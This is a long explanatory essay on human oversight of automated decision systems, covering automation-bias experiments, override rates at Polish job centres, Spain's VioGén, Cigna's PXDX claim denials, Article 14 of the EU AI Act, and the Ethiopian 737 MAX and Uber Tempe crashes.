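In hiring, the error may be a pattern that looks harmless in any single decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people in the United States choose job applicants to interview. In each round, participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Four were about equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other racial group, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Participants first chose without AI and then saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias was based on the behaviour of real language models.

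Without AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the AI recommended only white or only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, participants favoured the recommended group about 90 per cent of the time. When the AI's recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from them.

The design makes the 90 per cent figure look somewhat worse than it is. With three places to fill and one unsuitable candidate, every sensible choice had a 2–1 racial majority, so anyone who accepted both recommendations automatically "favoured" that group. Since the other candidates were equally good, a participant who wanted to save time also had little reason to disagree with the recommendations. But an employer's recruiters would often be in the same position, and it would not help a rejected applicant that each decision had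 been reasonable.

Some participants followed advice they said they didn't value. Among those who called the recommendations poor, the predicted chance of favouring white candidates for high-status jobs was still 44.6 percentage points lower when the AI favoured non-white candidates than when there was no AI. Wilson and colleagues collected these opinions afterwards and treat this analysis as exploratory, but it gives some reason to doubt that scepticism alone stops people from following an AI's biased advice.

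Results were more encouraging in a study of legal work. A court may grant a default judgment when the defendant doesn't respond, but someone still has to check that the claim meets the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people who made these checks with and without an AI assistant. The assisted reviewers relied on some incorrect recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they generally did better than either unassisted reviewers or the AI alone. Splitting a case into separate requirements may have helped, because each one gives the reviewer a specific question to answer.

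Lawyers' everyday use of AI is less reassuring. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown every year even though courts punish the people responsible. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes that judges have made the same mistake in their own orders. These are only the errors somebody caught, and nobody knows how many lawyers check their citations properly. But a lawyer with a legal database can look up a case in minutes, which means many of these errors must have gotten through because nobody checked.

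Software that flags suspicious citations could help, but it can also raise many false alarms. Liu and colleagues tested five models on 1,300 excerpts with planted errors. GPT-5, since superseded, did best, finding 84.4 per cent of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are right, was only 55 per cent. Together these figures imply that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. False alarms often cause people to stop using an aid, so a lawyer might start to ignore the warnings.

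### When explanations help

The mixed results may partly reflect how much work an explanation saves. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the output easier than doing the whole task alone. Otherwise they can increase it. Anyone can check a solution to a maze by tracing the path, but an officer who sees a list of the factors behind a fraud score can't tell from the list whether they add up to fraud.

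The software suspended the family's payment because two claims came from one address. That reason is true and easy to understand, and it makes the suspension look right. A longer explanation would only tell the officer more about how the system reached its mistake. A link to the property register would be more useful, because it would give her evidence from outside the system, and she could see in a minute that the building holds two flats.

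Extra text that adds no new evidence may not help people catch errors. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes or reoffending with the help of an AI model, and some also received a language model's written analysis of the AI's prediction. The analysis didn't significantly change their accuracy or how often they followed wrong predictions, whether they saw it all at once or in stages.

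Formats that make people compare alternatives look more promising. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, describes a "judicial" format that presents evidence both for and against a diagnosis. It improved accuracy and helped doctors trust the system to the right degree. Another design showed doctors similar past cases instead of highlighting regions on a scan, which also made them more accurate without making them complacent. The two studies had only 10 and 16 participants, so they justify larger experiments but not a redesign of hospital software.

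Making people more suspicious of a system doesn't always help. An officer who lifted every suspension would reverse all the software's wrongful suspensions, but also all its correct ones. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review that found under-reliance, the rejection of good advice, to be more common than over-reliance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance in ten of them, but also found clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust after seeing a system make mistakes, even when it was performing as expected.

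### What reduces automation bias

The remedy with the clearest rationale is to have people judge a case before they see the system's output. This works against anchoring in particular, because they already have their own view when the system's answer appears. *Trusting the Tool* calls this a "cognitive forcing function", meaning a measure that makes people think when they might otherwise accept an answer, and reports that such measures reduce over-reliance.

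In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they crossed an important threshold of 25 per cent to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38. Harmful changes therefore occurred in about 7 per cent of assessments, far less often than the mammogram study might suggest, but they still slightly outnumbered the corrections.

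Time pressure didn't make harmful changes more common, but it seemed to make them more serious, with final estimates further from the truth. The low rate of harmful changes alone can't prove that judging first protected the experts without a comparison to experts who saw the AI's estimate from the start.

Judging first also has a drawback when the system is usually right. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions made doctors significantly more accurate if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but barely helped if they came later. People who have already decided are less likely to adopt a system's errors, but also less likely to let it correct their own. Where the main purpose is oversight, as in the benefits office, that drawback is probably acceptable. The office could hide the score and the reasons until the officer had read the claim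 and recorded her own view. If it didn't have time to do this for every claim, it could do it for those where a mistake would leave a family unable to pay its rent.

A forced pause works on the same principle, but only if people have something useful to do during it. An officer who has to answer "how many flats are at this address?" during a thirty-second pause might well catch the error and save the family's rent. With only the same convincing explanation to look at, the officer may just approve the decision thirty seconds later.

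Another common proposal is to expose people to failures during training, as AESIA's "forced error" mode does. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's early experiences with a system strongly shape how they behave later. In the mammogram study, radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the wrong ones, and a new officer who sees only successes in her first week might draw the same conclusion they did. But a training course that shows only failures could make officers lose trust in the system, as clinicians sometimes have. It would make sense to teach officers which kinds of claim the software gets wrong, such as those from divided buildings, so they know where to focus.

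General advice about bias has less support. In the hiring experiment, some participants took a test of their unconscious racial associations before choosing candidates. They selected candidates who didn't fit common stereotypes up to 13 per cent more often, but the individual comparisons behind this figure weren't statistically significant. EDPS suggests showing users how confident the system is and training them in its strengths and limitations. Confidence figures could direct attention to doubtful cases, but they would also draw attention away from errors the system made with high confidence.

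The office could also make corrections easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A four-page form for lifting a suspension may therefore discourage officers from looking for mistakes, as well as delaying those who spot one.

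### What can the duty to "remain aware" achieve?

Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. On the weakest reading, a warning in the manual would be enough. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* warns of a considerable risk that providers will read it this way and argues that they would be wrong, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. On that view, providers must check whether their measures make people aware of the bias, and arguably whether the measures reduce it.

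The experiments support basing policy on the stronger reading. The physicians in Pakistan had spent twenty hours learning about AI, including how to judge its output, and some participants in the hiring experiment thought the recommendations were poor. Both groups still followed bad advice. If automation bias depends mainly on where people direct their attention, a person can know all about it and still not have enough attention left to check their four-hundredth claim.

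Enforcing the stronger reading would be difficult. One wrong decision rarely proves automation bias, since the officer might have checked the claim carefully and made an honest mistake. An investigator would need many decisions and some independent way of knowing which were right. It is feasible to check the number of flats in a building but much harder to check whether a shortlist is fair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* predicts that courts will rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the information that overseers received or look in the logs for decisions made too quickly, such as an officer confirming a suspension every eight seconds.

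The paper also proposes that the European standards on human oversight refer to the current state of research, so that companies would have to keep up with it. This is sensible because the evidence on explanations is still changing, and a fixed list of measures would soon be out of date. The standards might also include a checklist of known causes and remedies. Testing each oversight arrangement experimentally would be better still, but according to the paper, lawmakers would probably not require anything so expensive for every high-risk system.

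A duty that covers only this bias might also lead providers to overcorrect. They could protect themselves by designing software that encourages overseers to reject its output, which would harm the people affected when overseers overturned good decisions. The paper suggests that lawmakers may have accepted this risk deliberately, preferring some human error to a quiet transfer of decisions to machines.

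Rules that require a specific action are easier to enforce than a duty to be aware. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. An equivalent rule for the benefits office would require an officer to look up the building in the property register before a suspension for a shared address could stand. Article 14(4)(b) doesn't require such a rule, but an office could adopt one, and an inspector could check the register's access records to see whether officers had followed it.

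## Why do people who may override a system so seldom do it?

People who may override a system often accept its output because disagreeing brings more work and risk than agreeing. They may have to write a justification, fall behind on a target, or answer for the result if the system later proves right. Automation bias also discourages overrides, but even staff who distrust a system may follow it. A low override rate doesn't prove that anything is wrong, though, because people have little to override when a system is usually right.

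Suppose the benefits office has fixed its software, and case officers now have a working "lift suspension" button and permission to use it. Job centres in Poland, police in Spain and a health insurer in the United States have given staff a similar power, at least on paper. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, calls human oversight a centrepiece of global efforts to regulate governments' use of algorithms.

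### Overrides that need a justification

According to the digital rights report series GISWatch, Polish job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could apply for. It scored their answers to 24 questions. The software already held eight of the answers, such as age and education, and a counsellor filled in the rest during an interview, choosing from a fixed list. About a third of people were placed in the third and lowest "profile", which excluded them from most of the usual programmes. They had no right of appeal, so they depended heavily on the counsellor's power to change a wrong result.

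Counsellors rarely used this power. According to ministry figures cited in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018), 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, but they had changed only 0.58 per cent of all profiles. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. If a counsellor had profiled each of them once, 0.58 per cent would be one or two changes.

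Counsellors could accept the software's result without writing anything, but to change a profile they had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect. The software displayed a warning that "all the changes of profiles are registered in the system". The average interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and in 2015 more than two thirds took four minutes or less. If a justification took two minutes to write, it would have extended a four-minute interview to six minutes.

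Counsellors had little guidance on when to disagree with a score. Under the training materials, they could change the result if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and their answers. This mainly helps counsellors deal with people who lie to get more help, and is much less useful when they think an honest person has received the wrong score. The ministry also refused to publish the algorithm until a court ruled against it in 2016, which made it hard for outsiders to argue that a score was wrong.

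*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that counsellors were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it. It links this reluctance to ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance, the way managers passed the policy on to staff, and working conditions. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) adds professional and technical factors, and notes that earlier research had concentrated on the mental limitations that lead people to rely too much on automation. Its findings suggest that a job centre could train its counsellors to recognise automation bias and still see very few overrides if it left the form, the warning and the caseload unchanged.

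Some counsellors influenced the result without overriding it. The fixed answers about obstacles to work didn't include homelessness, so one counsellor recorded "too much competition" for homeless people, or a lack of job-seeking skills if she thought the problem was hygiene. Another strategy was to make sure homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever their score. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article by Jędrzej Niklas, reports that other staff adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. But for many, the computer's decision was final, although its designers had meant it only as advice.

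The 0.58 per cent figure therefore understates how much counsellors affected the outcome. But these workarounds were a poor substitute for open overrides. The unemployed person couldn't see which answers the counsellor had ticked, and anyone a counsellor steered into the third profile lost access to most support. To an inspector who looked only at the log, the counsellor would have appeared to agree with the computer.

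### What does a low override rate prove?

The Polish counsellors' override rate of 0.58 per cent would be excellent if the algorithm had been wrong in exactly the cases they changed. The rate alone is not enough to rule this out. Suppose officers at the benefits office override the software in 50 of 10,000 claims, a rate of 0.5 per cent. The table shows how well or badly they could have done.

| Claims the software got wrong | Overrides | Best case | Worst case |
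|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 50 | Officers correct 50 errors and 450 remain | Officers correct no errors and add 50, making 550 |
| 50 (0.5%) | 50 | Officers correct all 50 errors | Officers correct no errors and add 50, making 100 |

The officers' 50 overrides corrected at most 10 per cent of the software's errors if it got 500 claims wrong, but may have corrected all of them if it got 50 wrong. A manager who knows only the number of overrides can't tell which happened. She needs a separate estimate of how many claims were wrong, and she needs to know whether the officers overrode the right ones.

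The Polish evidence is stronger than the override rate alone because it includes what counsellors thought. If they had thought nearly every profile was correct, they would have had no reason to criticise the algorithm or work around it. The evidence still doesn't show how many profiles were wrong.

Police override Spain's VioGén system more often, but the stakes are also much higher. They use it to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. When a woman files a complaint, officers record which of 35 indicators are present, and the software assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" (often translated as negligible) to "extreme". The level determines how much police protection she gets. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers left the level unchanged in 95 per cent of cases. That figure comes from a 2014 source,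 but officials gave roughly the same one a decade later for a New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024).

Eticas, which audits algorithms, did this work without access to the ministry's data. At one point it writes that 95 per cent of police officers chose not to alter the score, but the figure refers to cases. As the Polish statistics show, half the staff can have used an override at some time while almost every case goes through unchanged.

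Under the rules Eticas describes, officers could raise the risk level but never lower it. This restriction is sensible, because wrongly lowering a woman's level could lead to her death, while wrongly raising it would use up some police time. But the 95 per cent may include cases where an officer thought the level was too high but could not lower it. The benefits office could adopt a similar rule by letting officers lift suspensions but not impose them.

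According to The Star, at least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after an assessment by VioGén. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that VioGén had scored 55 of the women as negligible or low risk. This doesn't show that officers should have overridden those 55 scores. A woman at low risk can still be killed, and some of the 55 may have shown none of the signs that would have justified a higher level.

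In 2021, about 87 per cent of all active cases were at the two lowest levels, compared with 56 per cent of the women in the review. The comparison is rough because the years don't match exactly, but it suggests that the score helps identify women in greater danger. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also describes the system's performance as reasonable, but reports that few police have training in gender violence and that some rely on the software blindly.

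Eticas cites research which found that officers relied on the automated score more as the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. This is better evidence of a problem. If officers had accepted scores only because they had checked them and found them right, a heavier workload shouldn't have made them agree more often. The scores might have improved at the same time, but it is more likely that officers had less time to look for reasons to disagree.

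### Targets that reward speed

An employer can also discourage disagreement by measuring how many cases people finish. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system at the American health insurer Cigna. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. PXDX compared each diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it, and flagged any mismatch. Former employees said doctors then signed the denials in batches without seeing the patients' records.

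Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor had denied 121,000 claims in two months. A former doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Each doctor received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. It also said it was "incorrect" that doctors could reject claims without examining them, though 1.2 seconds seems too short to examine a claim. Cigna declined to elaborate or answer detailed questions about the numbers, and former doctors confirmed that the system was for quick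 denials.

The documents don't show how often a doctor refused to sign, so nobody can calculate an override rate. They also don't show how many denials were wrong. Alan Muney, who helped develop PXDX, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and he may well have been right about most of them. He objected that individual review would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more doctors.

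Cigna's savings from this system depended on doctors not doing the work that the law seemed to expect of them. Former executives said that processing a denial in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to deny more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. A proper review of each denial could easily have cost more than that.

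Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent would. If that estimate held for the 300,000 denials, no one would have reconsidered 285,000 of them. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had found a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test, and Cigna eventually paid. A low appeal rate, like a low override rate, is poor evidence that the decisions were right, because many people will pay a few hundred dollars to avoid an argument.

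The Hospitalist reports that two Cigna plan members have sued the company in federal court in California, alleging that it broke the state's rules on fair review of claims. Another report, reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, describes a Cigna medical director who reviewed more serious cases that nurses had flagged for denial or were unsure about. By her account, she found errors in the files that could have led to wrongful denials, and the company told her to work faster or risk losing her job. One doctor's account can't show how common this was. But she had the authority to approve care and the knowledge to spot errors, and she still felt pressure to spend less time looking for them.

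The benefits office could create the same pressure without meaning to. If it ranked officers by how many suspensions they cleared in a week, an officer who telephoned the landlord about the two flats would fall behind a colleague who approved everything. Her manager might want careful reviews, but she would learn from the ranking that they counted against her.

### Who gets the blame?

Officers may also fear the consequences of overriding a system that turns out to have been right. EDPS lists this fear as one reason people don't use their formal authority, along with feeling unqualified to question a complex system. Suppose the case officer is 90 per cent sure that a suspension is wrong. If she lifts it, there is a one in ten chance that she has paid an invalid claim against the software's advice, with her name on the record. If she leaves it in place, there is a nine in ten chance that a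 family wrongly loses its rent money, but the mistake began with the software and may never come to light. Leaving the suspension in place may therefore be safer for her career, even though lifting it is clearly better for the family.

Agreeing with the system doesn't always protect the overseer, because a serious accident can lead to an inquiry into why nobody stepped in. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure in an automated system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person nearest the failure similarly protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation that built or used it.

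The case officer with the comment box is an extreme example because she had no control at all. An officer with a working override button could be in a similar position if she had four hundred suspensions to review in a week and a manager who questioned every override. If a family lost its home, the office could truthfully tell an inquiry that she had been free to lift the suspension, and might not mention that she never had time to check every case properly.

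The idea has limits, since some overseers deserve blame. An officer who had an hour for each case and spent it on her phone would have had plenty of control. The doctors who signed Cigna's denials are a harder case. Executives had designed the list and the batch process, though the doctors' names appeared on the letters to patients. But the doctors were experienced professionals, and ProPublica doesn't report that anyone forbade them to refuse. It seems fair to hold them partly responsible, as long as the executives who made careful review uneconomic are blamed too.

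Eticas notes that a woman's VioGén risk level determines how much protection she receives, but that nobody can say for certain whether the officer or the system is responsible for that decision. An officer who thinks the system is responsible has less reason to question a score, though a court might disagree.

### Putting the employer first

Some overseers see it as their job to do what the organisation wants, so an employer can put pressure on them without setting targets or issuing reprimands. This came up in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating.

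The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as "applicants". The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and played a game in which they received money and decided how much to return, as a stand-in for repaying a loan. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI system to predict who would do well. The "fair" kind ignored gender and nationality. The "generic" kind used both, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans.

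Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had recommendations from the fair system and a third from the generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more money if an applicant they had chosen did well.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants didn't follow the AI very closely. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following it. They were also no more likely to follow a fair system than a discriminatory one.

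The AI recommendations changed whom participants chose. Without AI, participants somewhat favoured women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic system it became a preference for men. The generic system also made participants less likely to choose Italians. Participants often disagreed with it, but many of these disagreements reflected their own preferences, such as favouring applicants from their own country, so the disagreements didn't reliably cancel out the system's bias. Frequent overrides are therefore no better proof of good oversight than rare ones.

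The professionals in this experiment went against the AI far more readily than the Polish counsellors or the Spanish police. They didn't have to justify their choices, and they had no queue and no manager looking at their record. This fits the view that people in real jobs hold back because of how their workplace treats disagreement. The comparison is only suggestive, because choosing between two strangers in an online study is very different from deciding how much protection a woman needs.

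The finding about employers comes from a smaller part of the study, in which 13 of the professionals volunteered for interviews and workshops. They distinguished their own biases from those of their organisation and of society, but saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their idea of fairness, they put the company first. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the centre's own summary, says that professionals "often prioritised company interests over fairness". Thirteen volunteers can't show how often this happens, but they show that some professionals don't see protecting applicants from their employer as part of their role.

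An overseer like this could have every power in Article 14 and still not correct a biased system if the bias suited the company. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she would lack fitting intentions, though she might think of herself as loyal and conscientious. A benefits office that praised its staff for stopping payments could get the same result.

Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Written guidance would have helped the Polish counsellors too, especially if it had covered errors by the software as well as dishonest answers. Guidance might work better if people could also discuss doubtful cases with colleagues. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that oversight depends on relationships among colleagues, developers and the people affected, and that AI systems may weaken these relationships when their output seems so certain that professionals stop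 asking one another for advice. Her essay is mainly theoretical, but an officer who would hesitate to contradict the software on her own might do so after a colleague had agreed with her.

Gaudeul and colleagues also recommend that organisations let overseers justify their overrides and review those overrides for bias. Their experiment supports this, since people often departed from a fair system to favour the applicants they liked. But the Polish job centres recorded every override and demanded a justification, and this seems to have discouraged counsellors from overriding the system, because staff have a reason to agree with a system when only their disagreements are examined.

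The benefits office could reduce this problem by requiring officers to record their findings whether they keep a suspension or lift it. Both decisions would then take the same effort, and a manager could review a sample of each. If recording findings on every claim took too much time, the office could require it for a random selection, so that an officer who kept a suspension would know she might have to explain that decision too.

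## Which powers does an overseer need, and how fast must they work?

An overseer needs at least one power that can change the outcome she is responsible for, and it has to take full effect within the intervention window. The case officer, for instance, has to be able to hold or override a suspension before Friday's payments go out.

### Six powers

Article 14(4)(d) and (e) of the AI Act cover the powers to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system in a safe state. Two more powers are useful in practice: keeping an output from taking effect until somebody has decided on it, and setting in advance the conditions under which the system may act without a person.

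Each power depends on something in the software and on a permission from the organisation, and each can exist on paper without changing anything:

| Power | What the software needs | What the overseer needs permission to do | How the power can be hollow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard | A way to finish the case without accepting the output | Decide against the system's advice | A later step uses the output anyway |
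| Hold | A queue that no output leaves automatically | Delay a case past its normal deadline | The hold expires and the output takes effect |
| Override | A new decision that replaces the old one wherever it has effects | Make that kind of decision | The system restores its own output overnight |
| Reverse | A record of the earlier state and a way to restore it | Reopen a case and pay any money owed | The decision changes but its consequences remain |
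| Stop in a safe state | A stop control and another way to do the work | Halt the system for everyone | The system stops but its earlier decisions stand |
| Set limits in advance | Rules that the system cannot bypass | Change those rules | The limits are so wide that they never apply |

Disregarding an output is the weakest of these powers because it works only when the output is advice. Even then, a recruiter may disregard a low score, but if the software also sends it to the manager who chooses whom to interview, the manager may still turn the applicant down because of it.

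A hold gives people time without settling the case, so its value depends largely on what happens when it ends. If the officer's hold lapsed after 24 hours and the suspension then went ahead, the family would be no better off. The office also has to make clear that it is holding the suspension, so that the rent money keeps coming, and not the payment, which the software had already held.

An override has to last. Suppose the officer lifts the suspension on Wednesday. That night the software rescores every claim, finds the same two households at one address and suspends the payment again, so the family still gets no money on Friday. The provider could prevent this by letting her record that the building holds two flats, or by blocking a new suspension on the same grounds unless the facts change.

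How much a reversal can fix depends on what has happened since the decision. The office can send the missing money on Monday, but it can't withdraw a landlord's eviction notice. If the software has also passed a fraud warning to other departments, somebody has to correct those departments' records too.

Limits set in advance can protect people whose cases nobody has time to read. For example, the office could bar the software from suspending payments to families with children, or cap the number of daily suspensions.

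One person doesn't need all six powers. Gaube and colleagues give an example in which a radiologist overrides a wrong output for one patient, a committee limits the AI to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends its use for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor. They call work on individual outputs the real-time layer of oversight. People in a systemic layer redesign or retrain the system, and those in a compliance layer enforce legal and contractual duties. An overseer who finds a risk she can't deal with can raise it with another layer, as the case officers could with a team leader.

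### When stopping a system doesn't restore control

Stopping a system can itself cause harm. Switching off a faulty smart insulin pump, one of AESIA's example systems, would prevent a wrong dose, but the patient would still need insulin. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people halt dangerous technology, Perez (2026) gives the example of a process plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the release of material that the operators want to prevent. Trained staff therefore have to shut the plant down in a particular order.

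For the benefits office, a safe state would probably mean paying every family its last approved amount while the software was off. The office would lose some money on invalid claims, but no family would miss its rent because of the halt.

Before Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, its pilots disconnected a faulty automatic function but couldn't undo what it had already done. The function, called MCAS, could push the Boeing 737 MAX's nose down by moving the stabiliser, a horizontal surface on the tail. MCAS was conventional automation, not AI, but a person overseeing an AI system can face the same problem.

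AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, which reproduces findings from the Ethiopian final report, explains that MCAS relied on a single sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise when MCAS activated wrongly and deal with it using their normal controls and an existing procedure.

When the sensor failed, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots pulled back on their controls and used electric switches to move the stabiliser back, but only partly reversed the movement. After MCAS had activated twice, they used the cut-out switches. According to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*, these interrupted MCAS but left the pilots with only a hand-operated wheel to move the stabiliser.

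The cut-out worked as a stop button. A timeline from BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, records a third automatic nose-down command that didn't move the stabiliser. But the stabiliser was still in a bad position. About a minute later, the captain asked whether the trim (the system for adjusting the stabiliser) was working, and the first officer replied that it wasn't, according to AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance (Updated)*.

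The Independent reports that the manual method failed because the aircraft was flying so fast. The pilots then switched the electric power back on to use their other controls. This also reconnected MCAS, which pushed the nose down again for about five seconds. The aircraft then began its final descent, and everyone on board died.

The pilots' actions also mattered. After an earlier 737 MAX crash, Boeing had told crews to counter unwanted movements with the electric switches and, if necessary, to disconnect the motor and use the wheel. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as saying that a crew following this procedure would have used the electric switches to reduce the forces on the controls. The article adds that the pilots had left the engines at take-off thrust, which helped MCAS overwhelm them.

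The controls might therefore have been enough if the pilots had used them in the right order and at a lower speed. But this is a lot to ask of people with a few minutes to work out what is wrong. A designer who relies on such a sequence should at least test it with ordinary users under realistic conditions, and should show those users which controls still work after each step.

The benefits office would have a similar problem if it could send payments only through the software that had suspended them. Staff could switch the software off to prevent new suspensions, but they would have to switch it back on to pay the family. A separate way to make payments would solve this if staff had practised using it.

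### Fitting the work into the window

Before an intervention can help, the overseer has to learn of the problem, read the case, decide what to do and act. All of this has to fit into the time available:

*alert delay + waiting time + reading time + deciding time + time for the action to take effect ≤ intervention window*

Designers can easily forget to allow time for an action to take effect. If the benefits office sends its payment file to the bank at noon on Thursday, an officer has until then, not Friday, to lift the suspension. If she lifts it on Thursday afternoon, her screen will show the correct status, but the family will still miss its rent.

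The waiting time depends on how many other cases there are. Suppose the software issues the week's 400 suspensions in one batch on Tuesday night, and a single officer has only Wednesday to review them. In a 7.5-hour day, she would have 67.5 seconds per claim to open the file, read it, make a decision and record it.

If each file takes six minutes, she can review 75 claims, or 19 per cent. The other 325 suspensions take effect without a review. If four of the 400 are wrong and she picks files at random, she will on average open fewer than one of the wrong ones. Most of the wrong suspensions would take effect even if she had every power in the table and were excellent at spotting errors.

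The full batch needs 40 hours of work, so the office could assign six officers to finish it in a day. It could instead give one officer three days, enough time to review 225 claims, or 56 per cent. The office could also sort the batch so that she read the cases with the most serious consequences first, but this would help only if it could identify those cases without reading the files.

With a hold, no suspension would take effect until she had read the claim. This would protect the families and shift the burden of delay to the office. But she could clear only 375 claims in a five-day week, so with 400 new ones arriving each week the backlog would grow by 25. The office might then be tempted to release the oldest cases automatically, letting those suspensions take effect before she had read the claims. A limit of 75 suspensions a day would be more sustainable if she could review them all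 the same day and had no other work.

This calculation is crude, because some files take one minute and others take an hour, and it assumes that the officer never takes a break or answers the phone. But these simplifications mostly make the office look better than it is, so an organisation that fails the calculation has good reason to doubt its oversight. EDPS's TechDispatch (2025) recommends that organisations provide "appropriate and sufficient time for review". Dividing the working day by the number of cases is a quick way to check whether that is possible.

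Gaube and colleagues write that whether an intervention is feasible also depends on how often people have to intervene, how much effort it takes, what it costs and what harm a mistaken intervention could do. For example, phoning the landlord may be feasible for two claims a day but not for forty.

### Two tenths of a second in Tempe

An overseer can also have excellent controls but no time to use them. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to oversee the system. She could take control immediately, without anyone's permission, by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob.

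According to the NTSB, which investigated the crash, the operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. The last six seconds went roughly as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Keeps changing its classification and doesn't brake for her | Still looking down |
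| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The system had been tracking the pedestrian for over five seconds, but each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, which made her path harder to predict. Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, and it relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies.

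The operator would have had much more time if she had been watching the road. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 243 feet away. A driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds and then braked as hard as the police thought possible on that road would have needed roughly 170 feet to stop. This rough calculation assumes that she would have recognised the danger by then, which is harder at night in a moving car than it seems in hindsight.

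An alert couldn't have given her that much time, because the system didn't detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. Even if it had sounded the alert at once, a person with that reaction time would have started braking too late. Uber's arrangement therefore depended on someone paying constant attention to a system that usually drove without help, a task that people do badly.

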